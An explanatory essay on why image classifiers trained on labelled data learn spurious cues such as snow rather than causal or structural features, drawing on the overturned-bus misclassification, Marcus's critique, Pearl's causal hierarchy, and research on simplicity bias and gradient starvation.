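# Why deep learning learns spurious correlations instead of causal and structural knowledge

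## The overturned school bus that was labelled a snowplow

Deep learning is a way of building software from examples. Engineers collect data, choose a neural network (a large arrangement of simple numerical units whose connections have strengths called weights) and run a procedure that adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit the data. Most image recognition, speech recognition and text generation now works this way. A persistent weakness of the method is that a network can come to depend on a *spurious correlation*, a link between a cue and a label that holds in the training data even though the cue isn't what makes the label correct. For example, photographs of snowplows usually contain snow, so a network may rely on the snow to identify them, although a snowplow is still a snowplow without it. Researchers disagree about where this weakness comes from, and about whether a network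 with enough data learns how things are built and what causes what.

A photograph that recurs in that dispute shows a yellow school bus lying on its side on a snowy road. It appears in the opening figure of *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2019), a study of how image classifiers handle familiar objects in odd positions. Inception-v3, a classifier from Google, labelled the photograph "snowplow" with a score of 0.92. The scores for all its categories add up to 1, so "school bus" scored at most 0.08. In the same figure, Inception-v3 correctly labelled a computer rendering of an upright bus seen from the front, with a score that rounds to 1.0. It labelled two more renderings of the bus, in stranger poses, "garbage truck" (0.99) and "punching bag" (1.0).

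### How the classifier came by its labels

Inception-v3 learned from ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 categories. In slides for a talk on the paper, Alcorn and colleagues reduce training to two steps, acquiring a labelled dataset and then training the network on it.

The network takes in the pixels of a picture and computes a raw score for each of the 1,000 classes. A formula called the softmax turns the raw scores into probabilities. If s(c) is the raw score of class c, then

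p(c) = exp(s(c)) / Σ exp(s(j)), with the sum running over all 1,000 classes j.

Every probability is then positive and the total is 1. The training program computes a penalty, called the loss, equal to −ln p, where p is the probability given to the picture's labelled class. A probability of 0.92 for the labelled class gives a loss of about 0.08. If the overturned bus had been in the training set with the label "school bus", a probability of at most 0.08 for that class would have given a loss of at least 2.53.

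The program next works out, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and shifts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this over the whole collection many times. Adjusting a model to lower its average error on the training examples is called *empirical risk minimisation*. It produced Inception-v3, whose top choice is right on 77.45% of ImageNet test pictures, which is impressive with a thousand answers to choose from.

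In this procedure, the network receives the word "snowplow" only as one class number among a thousand. It gets no information that the vehicle clears roads, or that the blade at the front matters more than the snow under the wheels. The blade is a *core feature*, a cue that belongs to the object, and the snow is a *spurious feature*, a cue that only accompanies it, but training adjusts the weights for both by the same rule. In the network's last layer, each weight changes in proportion to how active its feature was. If a detector for white ground and a detector for a steel blade both respond to a picture labelled "snowplow", both gain influence over that label.

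### The argument of Marcus and Davis

Gary Marcus, a psychologist who has criticised neural networks since the 1990s, and the computer scientist Ernest Davis see failures like this one as symptoms of a deeper problem. Their 2019 book *Rebooting AI* reprinted the bus photograph, along with a turtle that a network had mistaken for a rifle. Marcus illustrated the problem in an AI Podcast interview, *Gary Marcus*. A system can learn from its data that bottles and bottle caps go together without understanding that a thread on the cap fits a thread on the bottle, or that tightening the cap makes a seal and keeps the water in.

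The correlation between bottles and caps is real and often useful, because a model can use it to predict a cap wherever there is a bottle. It doesn't help with a cap whose thread has worn smooth, a cap from another bottle, or the question of why a half-turned cap drips. Everyday knowledge of how such objects work also takes many pages to write down. Marcus recalled that he and Davis had produced a paper of about 45 pages on what one must know to understand a container, and that Davis needed about three months to get the logical statements right.

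Marcus grants that nobody has devised anything better for learning labels from millions of labelled pictures, and in the Nautilus essay *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (2018) he wanted to keep deep learning as one tool among several. He objects that such training rewards the network for getting the label right, however it got there. Where an association is enough to get the label right, training exerts no further pressure to learn the mechanism behind it. A high score on test pictures from the same source therefore cannot show whether the network has learned anything more than associations, because associations and understanding would give the same answers on those pictures. The answers differ when circumstances change. Marcus argued in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) that a system without an internal model of the situation will then get some things right and others wrong, and nobody can count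 on it.

Marcus and Davis instead want what they call deep understanding, the capacity to look at any scenario and answer a journalist's questions about it (who, what, where, why, when and how). Marcus thinks this requires detailed internal models of the outside world. Such a model, commonly called a *world model*, represents how a situation is structured and how it changes, so a system can use it to answer questions it didn't encounter in training.

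Marcus explained the error in his Nautilus essay, which he finished just as he learned of the study by Alcorn and colleagues. Philosophers, he wrote, distinguish features that tend to accompany a category from features that belong to it. Snow is often present when snowplows are, but it need not be, while a snowplow should have a plow unless someone has dismantled it. By implication, the network had classified the bus by the snow despite the missing plow.

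Marcus's interviewer, Lex Fridman, pointed out that a network may form an abstraction even if its training does not require one. If something about threads helped to predict labels, a large enough network might learn to encode threads, perhaps in a form that people cannot read. Marcus saw some truth in this but thought the answer was "at least partly no". He cited his 1998 experiments, in which networks that had learned to copy even numbers could not copy odd ones. He had already conceded in the Nautilus essay that nobody has a formal proof of what deep learning cannot do. By Marcus's account, Yann LeCun, one of the founders of deep learning, expected the missing knowledge to come from an algorithm that learns by predicting the next frame of a video. Marcus replied that he had never seen a system reliably predict from video which containers would leak.

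That last reply dates from around 2019, and claims about what nobody has yet built go out of date quickly. The claim about what labels reward has held up better because it is about the training procedure and applies to any classifier trained in the ordinary way on labelled pictures. It establishes that such training *permits* a network to learn only associations, but it takes an experiment to show whether a particular network did so.

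### Four questions about a snowplow

"Understanding" here covers several kinds of knowledge, and a system could have one and lack another. We can distinguish them by the questions each would let someone answer about a snowplow.

Estimating how likely a large vehicle in a photograph of a snowy street is to be a snowplow requires only *correlational knowledge*, which is knowledge of which things occur together. Anyone with enough labelled photographs could make this estimate by counting how often the large vehicle in such scenes is a snowplow.

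Keeping a city's snowplows in the depot all winter would not reduce snowfall, but counting how often snow and snowplows appear together cannot show this. That takes *causal knowledge*, which is knowledge of what would change if someone altered something, beyond what people usually observe together. Keeping the plows in the depot is an *intervention*, which means setting a variable by action instead of observing the value it happens to have. In *Deep learning nails correlation. Causation is another matter*, Marcus illustrates the difference with an old statisticians' joke. Across the whole population, people with bigger hands have bigger vocabularies, because adults have larger hands than children and know more words. Hand growth does not itself increase vocabulary. A system with only the measurements can pick out people who probably have large vocabularies, a use Marcus accepts, but it cannot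 determine what would enlarge a vocabulary.

Marcus's discussion of interventions also shows that he objects to a way of learning more than to machines as such. In the longer interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Gary Marcus*, he imagines a robot that lifts a bottle, tries putting a cap on it, turns the bottle upside down and sees when the cap falls off. Such a robot would collect the evidence that labelled pictures of bottles lack.

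*Structural knowledge* is knowledge of an object's parts, their arrangement and the rules that govern them. For a snowplow, it includes where the blade sits relative to the wheels and cab, and where the blade would be if the truck lay on its side. This kind of knowledge bears most directly on the photograph. When a bus tips over, its wheels, windows and roof keep their places relative to one another, and only their relation to the road and the camera changes. A viewer who knew the arrangement could use it to recognise the bus.

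Explaining why a snowplow's blade is curved, or judging whether a crew could clear the road with a steel door bolted to a tractor, requires *functional knowledge*, which is knowledge of what an object is for and how its form serves that purpose. Marcus listed "what they are for" among the facts about objects that deep learning was far from handling in a 2012 passage, which he reprints in the Nautilus essay. In the podcast, he returns to the idea with the example of a cheese grater's sharp holes.

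People often have some of these four kinds of knowledge about an object without the others. Many drivers can recognise a snowplow without knowing what raises its blade. So a correct label is possible without knowledge of causes, structure or function, and a wrong label does not show which of them was missing.

### Shortcuts and shifts

The technical vocabulary for shortcut learning comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), by Robert Geirhos and colleagues. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that scores well on data like the training data but fails when a spurious correlation no longer holds. The correlation is in the data, and the shortcut is the network's use of it to make decisions.

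Suppose a training set holds 1,300 pictures of snowplows and 1,300 of school buses, and that snow is visible in 1,200 of the snowplow pictures but only 13 of the bus pictures. The rule "if there is snow, answer snowplow; otherwise answer school bus" gets 1,200 snowplows and 1,287 buses right, which is 2,487 out of 2,600, or nearly 96%, without using any property of either vehicle. But it gets all 13 buses in snow and all 100 snowplows on bare ground wrong, so its accuracy on each of those subgroups is zero. Researchers who suspect a shortcut therefore look at *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst, which is usually one where the spurious correlation is reversed.

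In a northern town in January, where every bus drives through snow, the same rule would label every bus a snowplow, even though the vehicles have not changed. The *training distribution* is the probability of each kind of example in the training data, and a change in those probabilities between training and use is a *distribution shift*. Examples that are rare or absent in training are *out-of-distribution*.

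The training data included school buses but, as far as anyone can tell, not overturned ones, so an overturned bus is out-of-distribution in its pose but not its category. Alcorn and colleagues stress the difference between this case and an object from no known category, which a classifier can reasonably decline to label. A school bus should be labelled correctly at any angle, and a self-driving car that meets one lying across the road has to estimate at least some of its properties, because the bus still blocks the road if the classifier rejects the image.

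A distribution shift can also hurt a network that takes no shortcut. For example, a classifier that recognizes snowplows by their blades can fail when thick fog hides the blade. So Inception-v3's failure on an unusual picture of a bus does not by itself show that a shortcut caused it.

### What went wrong with this one picture

The mislabelling would support Marcus's argument if the snow caused it, and that explanation has some independent support. Alcorn and colleagues note that earlier researchers had found that classifiers could sometimes correctly name an object that had been removed from the picture, using only the background. A network that can do this has learned to associate objects with their backgrounds, so the background could also mislead it.

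The bus's yellow paint is another possible cause, since many snowplows are yellow or orange. Colour alone seems a weak explanation because school buses are more uniformly yellow, which should have favoured "school bus" at least as strongly. It could still have contributed if the tipped shape no longer resembled a bus and the main remaining cue was a big yellow vehicle on white ground.

Alcorn and colleagues favour the bus's pose as the explanation for the error. They say the classifier recognises the bus extremely well from the front but fails when it is too close or flipped over, and their experiments with rendered objects confirm that a change of pose alone can make Inception-v3 misclassify an object. They used a plain grey background because scenery would have made it harder to tell how the network recognises the object itself. This suited their purpose, but it means the experiments don't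 show whether the snow contributed to the snowplow label.

Another possibility is that ImageNet contains no overturned buses. Its pictures are photographs that people chose to take, and people seldom photograph a bus on its side. Alcorn and colleagues took a random selection of their rendered poses and, for each one, retrieved the five most similar pictures from the roughly 1,300 training pictures of the same object. They measured similarity using the internal features of another network, AlexNet. They found nothing that resembled the odd poses for the school bus or the other objects they looked at. This makes a gap in the training data likely, but it doesn't confirm one for the photograph of the bus in the snow, because they searched only with renderings.

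Alcorn and colleagues distinguish two possible explanations for such errors. One is that ImageNet is heavily biased toward common poses, and the other is that the networks are not robust even to slight changes in poses they have seen. Both could be true, but they would call for different remedies. If the only problem is missing pictures, a few hundred photographs of overturned buses might fix it. If the network doesn't represent a bus as an arrangement of parts that stays the same when the bus rolls over, it would probably fail again on the next odd angle, or on an overturned tram.

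Marcus has not always described the picture the same way. In 2018 he pointed to the snow. The caption in *Rebooting AI* describes the bus as "in an unusual position" and doesn't mention the snow. By 2020 he described a bus tipped on its side in the context of a snowy road, and attributed the error to orientation and context together. This last description is the safest because it doesn't choose between the two explanations.

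This one photograph can't show whether the snow or the bus's pose caused the error. Under softmax, the ratio of two probabilities depends only on the difference between their raw scores. With a probability of 0.92 for "snowplow" and at most 0.08 for "school bus", the raw score for "snowplow" must have been higher by at least ln(0.92/0.08), or about 2.4. The snow could have produced that gap by raising the snowplow score, the pose could have produced it by lowering the bus score, or both could have contributed, along with the paint. These effects may not even add up to the total, because a network may respond to snow and a tipped vehicle together in a way that it responds to neither alone. The photograph also can't show how often the network misclassifies buses in snow or buses on their sides, because Alcorn and colleagues took it from the Internet to illustrate a failure, not as a random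 sample.

Testing these explanations requires several pictures of the same bus that differ in one respect at a time: upright on snow, overturned on dry asphalt, and overturned on snow but painted white. If snow alone caused the error, the classifier should lean toward "snowplow" for the upright bus on snow and still label the overturned bus on asphalt "school bus". If it labelled the bus on asphalt "garbage truck" instead, as it did one of the renderings, the most likely explanation would be that the pose made it stop choosing "school bus" and the snow made it choose "snowplow".

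## What labelled pictures leave undetermined

If the snow did push Inception-v3 toward "snowplow", the network may still have learned the patterns in its training data correctly. An invented example shows how this could happen.

Suppose a training set holds 500 pictures of snowplows and 500 of school buses. Snow is visible in 95% of the plow pictures and 5% of the bus pictures. A blade is visible in 90% of the plow pictures (the rest were taken from behind the truck) and in none of the bus pictures. The rule "snow means plow" gets 475 plows and 475 buses right. The rule "blade means plow" gets 450 plows and all 500 buses right. Both rules are 95% accurate, so accuracy is no basis for choosing between them.

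A network can also combine the two cues. If they are independent within each class, so that a plow's blade is visible as often in snow as on bare road, multiplying their percentages gives the share of each class that shows each combination. Because the classes are equally large, Bayes' rule gives the probability of a plow as the plow share divided by the sum of the two classes' shares.

| The picture shows | Share of plow pictures | Share of bus pictures | Probability of a plow |
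|---|---|---|---|
| Snow and a blade | 85.5% | 0% | 100% |
| Snow, no blade | 9.5% | 5% | 66% |
| A blade, no snow | 4.5% | 0% | 100% |
| Neither | 0.5% | 95% | 0.5% |

The most accurate predictor based on these two cues labels a picture "plow" if it shows snow or a blade. It is right on 99.5% of the plows and 95% of the buses, or 97.25% overall. So a network that detected every visible blade would still gain 2.25 percentage points of accuracy by also using the snow.

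A bus on a snowy road falls in the row with snow and no blade. In this collection, the probability that a vehicle in that row is a plow is 0.095/(0.095 + 0.05), or about 66%, so the predictor with the lowest achievable error wrongly calls every bus in snow a plow. More pictures of the same kind would not change this. As *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) explains, when examples come independently from one unchanging distribution, theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm converges to the lowest achievable error.

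Relying on snow fails in a town where every picture has snow. If plows and buses are still equally common there, the snow rule and the best predictor both label every picture a plow, so their accuracy falls to 50%, while the blade rule's stays at 95%.

That makes the blade look like the right cue, but only to someone who knows what the label means. The same table could describe 1,000 photographs of the road outside a plow depot, half labelled "winter" and half "summer", with snow in 95% of the winter pictures and 5% of the summer ones, and a blade in 90% of the winter pictures and none of the summer ones. Now the snow is close to what makes the label correct, and the blade merely accompanies it. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) calls a training problem *underspecified* when several cues would each allow perfect accuracy on the training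 set. Whoever chooses the task the model is used for can then always pick one that depends on the cue the model neglected. Neither cue is perfect in the snowplow example, but the labelled pictures still don't determine which one is right.

### Seeing snow and spreading it

In a *causal graph*, an arrow runs from each cause to each of its direct effects. The simplest graph for the snowplow pictures has one arrow from winter to snow on the road, another from winter to the kind of vehicle (cities send plows out in winter), and a third from the vehicle to the visible blade. No arrow joins the snow and the vehicle, since snow and plows appear together only because winter makes both more likely.

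One could argue that the graph should have an arrow from snow to vehicle, since many cities send out plows because there is snow on the road. This makes no difference to recognising a vehicle that is already in the picture, because adding snow under a bus doesn't turn it into another vehicle.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that separates observation from intervention. P(plow | snow) is the probability of a plow among scenes that happen to have snow, 95% in the example. P(plow | do(snow)) is the probability of a plow after someone has put the snow there. Spreading artificial snow in July doesn't change the season, so in the simplest graph the intervention removes the arrow from winter to snow, and the probability of a plow stays at 50%.

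The two quantities can even support opposite conclusions. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an imaginary drug. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease, and the drug saves them but kills everyone else. Doctors mostly prescribe it for high blood pressure, a symptom that only resistant patients show. In the hospital's records, 74% of treated patients survive, against 32% of untreated patients. But if everyone took the drug, 25% would survive, and if nobody did, 40% would. The drug looks good in the records because 74% of the people who received it were resistant.

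Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. *Association* questions are about which things occur together. The note *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* gives the example of customers who buy toothpaste being more likely to buy floss, which a shop can work out from its sales records. *Intervention* questions are about what an action would do, such as doubling a price. The shop can't work this out from past sales alone, because customers would react to the new price. *Counterfactual* questions are about what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. In the drug example, only about 2% of the untreated patients who died would have lived if they had taken the drug. No experiment could measure this figure directly, because it would mean going back and treating patients who have already died.

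Another counterfactual question is whether Inception-v3 would have classified the same bus as a "school bus" if it had been lying on dry asphalt, but a researcher can test this one.

Bareinboim and colleagues place supervised learning (training on labelled examples) at the level of association in their table of the hierarchy, and *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) still places it there.

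### Three mechanisms behind the same pictures

The table below describes three processes that could produce the snow and the vehicles. In each, half the scenes have snow, half have plows, and 95% of the snowy scenes have plows.

| Mechanism | How a scene comes about | Chance of a plow after someone spreads snow | Chance of snow after someone parks a plow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow brings plows | A coin decides whether it snows; the vehicle follows the snow 95% of the time | 95% | 50% |
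| Plows bring snow | A coin decides the vehicle; the snow follows the vehicle 95% of the time | 50% | 95% |
| Winter brings both | A coin decides the season; snow always follows it and the vehicle does so 95% of the time | 50% | 50% |

A million photographs from any of these worlds would show the same pattern of snow and plows as a million from the others, so the photographs alone cannot rule out the absurd idea that plows bring snow. The same ambiguity arises with any other numbers, because the probability of seeing snow and a plow together equals both P(snow) × P(plow | snow) and P(plow) × P(snow | plow). Any table of joint observations could therefore arise with either one as the cause of the other.

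Bareinboim and colleagues proved more generally that for any causal model, another model produces the same observations but gives a different answer about some intervention. Their Causal Hierarchy Theorem also shows that knowing the results of every intervention almost always leaves some counterfactual question open. A causal model drawn at random has zero probability of being an exception. Neither more data of the same kind nor more computing can answer these open questions.

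Their proof also applies when there is no correlation. Suppose half of all patients take a treatment, half recover, and the two are unrelated in the records. The treatment may do nothing. Or a quarter of all patients may be people who recover only if treated, and all of them happened to go untreated. Treating everyone would then raise recovery from one half to three quarters. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) examines the same problem in a finite deterministic system, where several models fit one recorded history and differ only when somebody intervenes.

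### What photographers choose to photograph

A collection can also acquire the snow correlation without any causal link between snow and vehicles in the street. Mooij, Peters and colleagues (2014), in *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data*, describe a mechanic who sees only cars that won't start. Flat batteries and broken starters may be unrelated across all cars, but among the mechanic's cars, those with a charged battery are much more likely to have a broken starter, because something must be stopping them from starting.

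Photographers select scenes in much the same way. Suppose that in some town plows and buses both stand outdoors every day and snow lies on half the days, so the type of vehicle is independent of snow. Photographers may still prefer to photograph plows in snow, because a plow on dry asphalt makes a dull picture. If they are 19 times as likely to photograph a given plow in snow as on bare road, and have the opposite preference for buses, then 95% of their plow pictures and 5% of their bus pictures will show snow, as in the example.

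*Salient Object Detection* (2014), a survey, summarises three kinds of bias that the computer vision researchers Torralba and Efros identified in image datasets. *Selection bias* comes from a preference for certain kinds of picture. *Capture bias* comes from how pictures are composed, most often from the habit of putting the subject in the middle. This habit is so strong that a simple model that always picks the centre of the image often outscores models designed to predict where people look. *Negative set bias* comes from a poor selection of pictures of everything else. If the only alternatives to snowplows are buses on dry roads, a model can distinguish them by the snow alone. Some of ImageNet's other categories also appear in snow, so a model could not identify a snowplow there from snow alone, though it might from snow together with a large vehicle.

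*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) argues that collecting images without a careful plan will almost certainly give biased results. It points out that people who assemble datasets tend to use convenient sources, such as search engines and older datasets, and that people who volunteer photographs differ from the general population in where they live and how wealthy they are.

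Researchers can measure some of the information about a label that lies outside the labelled object. *Balancing the Picture* (2023) covered every person in a set of captioned photographs with a black box and trained a classifier to predict the person's labelled gender from what remained. Given one picture from each gender group, the classifier ranked them correctly 63.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 71.9% for a classifier that saw the people. Some of that signal may have come from the boxes, which still showed each person's position and size in the frame.

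Taking new photographs under controlled conditions removes some of these clues. *Can Deep Learning Recognize Subtle Human Activities?* (2020) retrained the network AlexNet to classify such photographs by whether a person was drinking, reading or sitting. Its accuracy was about 63% for drinking, 48% for reading and 63% for sitting, where guessing would get about half right. These photographs were harder to classify than the other pictures collected for the study, in which the background often revealed the answer.

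### Where the missing information could come from

Mucsányi and colleagues compare the development of a model to a closed physical system. Information about the right cue can come only from the dataset, its labels, the engineers' knowledge or the preferences built into the network's design. Anyone who wants a network to rely on the blade over other cues has to add something that favours it.

Intervening is the most direct way to test whether one thing causes another. Mooij and colleagues say that X causes Y if setting X to different values gives different distributions of Y. An experimenter who shovels snow under 100 buses, photographs them and labels the pictures "school bus" has recorded the result of such a test. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) treats test pictures with unusual backgrounds, such as cows away from pasture, as if someone had intervened on the background. It cautions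 that this reading depends on strong assumptions, for example that no hidden factor influences both the background and the label.

Pictures from several *environments* can help without anyone having to move snow. An environment is a source of data, such as one hospital or one season, within which the correlations stay the same. Suppose we add 500 plows and 500 buses from the town where every picture has snow to the original collection. A vehicle in snow without a blade now has only about a 16% probability of being a plow, so the best predictor calls it a bus. This change comes from ordinary counting and involves no causal reasoning. Other methods, of which invariant risk minimisation is the best known, look explicitly for links that hold in every environment, such as the link between blades and plows here, but not the one between snow and plows. Yoshua Bengio, another founder of deep learning,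 has proposed extracting causal relationships from the way distributions change, an idea that Marcus likes but considers insufficient.

However, the environments help only if some pictures break the usual pairing of vehicle and road conditions, for example by showing buses in snow or plows on bare roads. If one city supplied only plows in snow and another only buses on dry roads, the name of the city would match the label and add no information. Mucsányi and colleagues make this point about datasets in which the irrelevant cue coincides with the source of the picture.

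Time order rules out some causal graphs, because effects do not come before their causes. If a video shows snow falling overnight and plows leaving the depot the next morning, those plows did not cause that snow. A common cause could still have acted on the snow first and on the plows later.

Researchers can also supply assumptions. A common one, *faithfulness*, is that any independence between two variables in the data comes from missing arrows, not from effects that happen to cancel. In the snowplow example, snow and blade are independent within each class. Faithfulness therefore rules out a graph in which snow and blade separately cause the kind of vehicle, because they would then be dependent within each class, like the battery and starter among the mechanic's cars. It does not determine the direction of the link between snow and vehicle.

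With only two variables, researchers need a stronger assumption to tell which one causes the other. Mooij and colleagues tested the assumption that the effect equals some function of the cause plus noise independent of the cause. An equation of that form usually fits in only one direction. On 100 real pairs, including altitude and temperature at weather stations, one of the best methods found the right direction about 63% of the time, plus or minus 10 points, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers wanted more pairs before calling the result statistically significant.

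*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) measures, in bits, how much information about interventions is missing from observations. It finds that for systems of n yes-or-no variables, this gap can grow in proportion to n². Knowing the complete causal graph closes the gap, provided that every combination of values has some chance of occurring. Assuming faithfulness without knowing the graph leaves a gap that can still grow slightly faster than n. Hidden common causes can leave a gap even when the graph of the observed variables is known.

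### Can a system trained on correlations hold causal knowledge?

These results don't show that a system that learned from correlations can't have causal knowledge, although critics of deep learning find that conclusion attractive. The theorem is about which answers the data determine. Even when the data leave an answer open, a network might have the right one because its design happened to favour it, much as a person can guess correctly that the blade matters. Bareinboim and colleagues add that their theorem isn't a general impossibility result, since much of the field studies how observations and modest assumptions together answer causal questions.

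The argument also assumes that training data contain only passive observations. A network trained to predict survival from the hospital records in the drug example will estimate 74% with the drug and 32% without. If the same network is trained with the same loss and program on records of a trial in which a coin decided who got the drug, it will estimate 25% and 40%, the survival rates that result from intervening. The network fits associations both times, but in the trial data those associations are the causal effects. Records of games, robots and software tests also contain interventions, and researchers have trained networks passively on such records to see whether they learn causal strategies.

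Text is another source of causal knowledge, because people write down what causes what. Pearl had argued that machine learning was confined to association. When Mackenzie (2023) asked him in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* whether that had changed, he replied, "It has," because the data are now text, which may contain information about interventions and counterfactuals. A model can learn which words tend to follow the question "Does smoking cause lung cancer?" and so give a correct causal answer without seeing any patient records. One causality researcher interviewed on Microsoft's *AI Frontiers* had expected ChatGPT to fail that question, because language models learn only from observations. ChatGPT answered it correctly, and also answered that lung cancer does not cause smoking.

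Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, accept that text offers a "loop hole" in the theorem but doubt that a model which uses it understands anything. Measurements from many weather stations and an encyclopedia article can both lead to the conclusion that altitude lowers temperature. They argue that learning from the measurements is what people mean by understanding, while a model that recites the article will recite a false one just as readily. The problem with this test of understanding is that people also get most of their causal knowledge secondhand, as most did when they learned that smoking causes cancer.

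A more important question is whether a system can use a causal fact in a case nobody has described to it. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) distinguishes between knowing a causal relation from experience or common sense, such as that a hot stove burns, and deducing one from correlations by formal rules. Pearl told Mackenzie that ChatGPT had, after some prompting, correctly explained that a prisoner would still have died if one of two riflemen had held his fire. He thought it would need prompting from scratch for a problem about inoculations with the same structure, because it had no causal model to carry over. That was a prediction about the ChatGPT of 2023, and checking such predictions requires tests of trained models.

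None of this helps much with Inception-v3, which had no text to learn from and no record of anyone moving a bus. For such a classifier, the theory implies that labels and pictures like those in the example cannot by themselves establish that the blade matters and the snow doesn't, though they don't force the network to rely on snow either. When several rules fit about equally well, the training procedure determines which one the network learns. Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step, tends to favour cues that are easy to compute.

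## Why training settles on the easier cue

In the snow-and-blade collection, the snow improved accuracy because some plow pictures did not show the blade. If every plow picture showed it, this core feature would predict the label perfectly, and a network could fit all the training pictures while ignoring the snow. Networks often use the spurious feature even in such cases. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, trained a standard image network, ResNet-50, to tell blond from dark hair in 162,000 photographs of celebrities. The hair determines the label, but most of the blond people in this collection are women, and only 0.85% of the photographs show blond men. The network correctly classified 94.6% of test pictures overall but only 40.4% of those showing blond men.

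### One gradient step

A model with two weights can show how this happens. The label y is +1 for a plow and −1 for a bus. The core feature is +1 if there is a blade and −1 if there isn't, so it always agrees with the label. The spurious feature is +3 for snow and −3 for bare road, and its sign agrees with the label in 95% of pictures. Its size is 3 rather than 1 because snow fills more of the picture than a blade does.

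The model multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results to get a score. The *margin* m is the score times y, so it is positive when the model is right and large when the model is confidently right. The logistic loss, ln(1 + exp(−m)), is the two-class version of the loss that trained Inception-v3. In each step of gradient descent, a picture pushes each weight by

y × (feature value) × 1/(1 + exp(m)).

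The last factor is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong label. With both weights at zero, it is one half for every picture. At a learning rate of 1, the first step adds the average push to each weight:

- Core weight: ½ × 1 = 0.5
- Spurious weight: ½ × 3 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 1.35

A typical picture, in which both cues agree with the label, now has a margin of 0.5 + 3 × 1.35 = 4.55, so the model gives the wrong label a probability of only about 1%. An exception, such as a bus in snow, has a margin of 0.5 − 4.05 = −3.55, and the model gives the wrong label a probability of about 97%. Typical pictures therefore hardly push the weights any more. The next push on the core weight is 0.95 × 0.010 + 0.05 × 0.972, or about 0.06, down from 0.5. More than four fifths of it comes from the exceptions, which are one picture in twenty.

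| Steps | Core weight | Spurious weight | Margin of typical pictures | Margin of exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.35 | 4.55 | −3.55 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.23 | 4.26 | −3.14 |
| 11 | 1.17 | 0.74 | 3.39 | −1.04 |
| 23 | 1.87 | 0.61 | 3.71 | 0.03 |

The model needs 23 steps to get the exceptions right. Its core weight takes 11 steps to reach 1.17, but would have taken three without the snow.

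The spurious weight settles near ln(19)/6, or 0.49, and never returns to zero. At that value, the pushes from typical pictures and exceptions cancel. The core weight keeps growing roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps, so the snow counts about a quarter as much as the blade after 1,000 steps and about a ninth as much after a million. After 1,000 steps, the model would still label a plow on bare road a bus if its blade were hard to see and registered as 0.2 instead of 1.

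The size of the spurious feature matters a great deal. If snow were coded as ±1, the first step would give it a weight of 0.45, and the model would immediately get every exception right. If the spurious feature has size B and agrees with the label in a fraction p of pictures, it outweighs the perfect cue after one step whenever B² × (2p − 1) is greater than 1. A cue of size 3 that agrees only 60% of the time meets this condition. A cue can therefore outweigh a much more predictive one early in training if it is *available* enough, meaning that the network picks it up strongly and easily.

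In a real network, availability depends on more than size. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Hermann and Lampinen with colour, shape and texture. In these experiments, training made a network rely more on useful features that researchers could already partly read out of it before training.

### Simple cues and complex cues

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measure how easy a cue is by counting the straight pieces in the simplest boundary that separates the classes as well as possible using that cue alone. The boundary needs one piece if all plows score above zero on the cue and all buses below, but four if plows and buses alternate in five bands along the scale. *Simplicity bias* is the tendency of trained networks to rely on the cue that is easiest to compute, which by this measure is the one that needs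 the fewest pieces.

Their theorem concerns a network with one hidden layer, trained on data with two cues that each predict the label perfectly, plus many coordinates of random noise. The simple cue separates the classes with a single cut, while the complex cue needs two. After a few steps of gradient descent, the weights on the simple cue are larger than those on the complex cue by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of coordinates. The complex cue's weights have hardly moved from their random starting values. The proof assumes small random starting weights, a large training set and fixed output-layer weights.

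Shah and colleagues tested which cue a network was using by shuffling one cue across the test examples, which breaks its link to the label. They stacked pictures in pairs, always with a handwritten 0 above a car and a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four well-known image networks learned the task perfectly. Shuffling the vehicles did not change their predictions, but shuffling the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. One of the four networks reached 95.4% accuracy when it had to classify the vehicles without digits, so the vehicles were not too hard to learn.

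Networks can learn a simple cue even when more complex cues would make them more accurate. In another dataset from Shah and colleagues, the simple cue allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each complex cue allowed 100%. Small networks trained on all the cues reached about 95% on new data, and their accuracy fell to chance when the simple cue was shuffled. When the simple cue was removed from the training data, the same networks learned the complex cues and reached 100%. Shah and colleagues tried many training settings and none helped, though they caution that others might.

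These results come from data built so that one cue is much simpler than the rest. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that such studies used partly artificial datasets because the field had no general, rigorous definition of a feature. Nobody has counted how many pieces a decision boundary needs to separate snow from asphalt, or a blade from a bumper, in photographs. Shah and colleagues hypothesize that spurious features are usually the simple ones.

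### Gradient starvation

The drop in the push on the core weight from 0.5 to 0.06 is an example of *gradient starvation*, in which learning one feature removes most of the training signal for another. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term to describe how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones.

Pezeshki and colleagues formally defined gradient starvation: one feature starves another if making the first stronger in the data leaves the trained network responding less to the second. They proved that when two features of unequal strength are coupled, meaning that the same examples carry both, the stronger starves the weaker. The proof covers two classes and two weakly coupled features, in a network so wide that its weights barely move in training, which makes its output approximately a linear function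 of the weights.

A small change in the training data can make a network ignore a feature it would otherwise use. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units on two interlocking crescents of points, and it learned a curved boundary that used both the horizontal and the vertical position. When they moved the crescents just far enough apart for a straight line to separate them, the network used only the horizontal position. Longer training and several standard adjustments did not restore the curved boundary.

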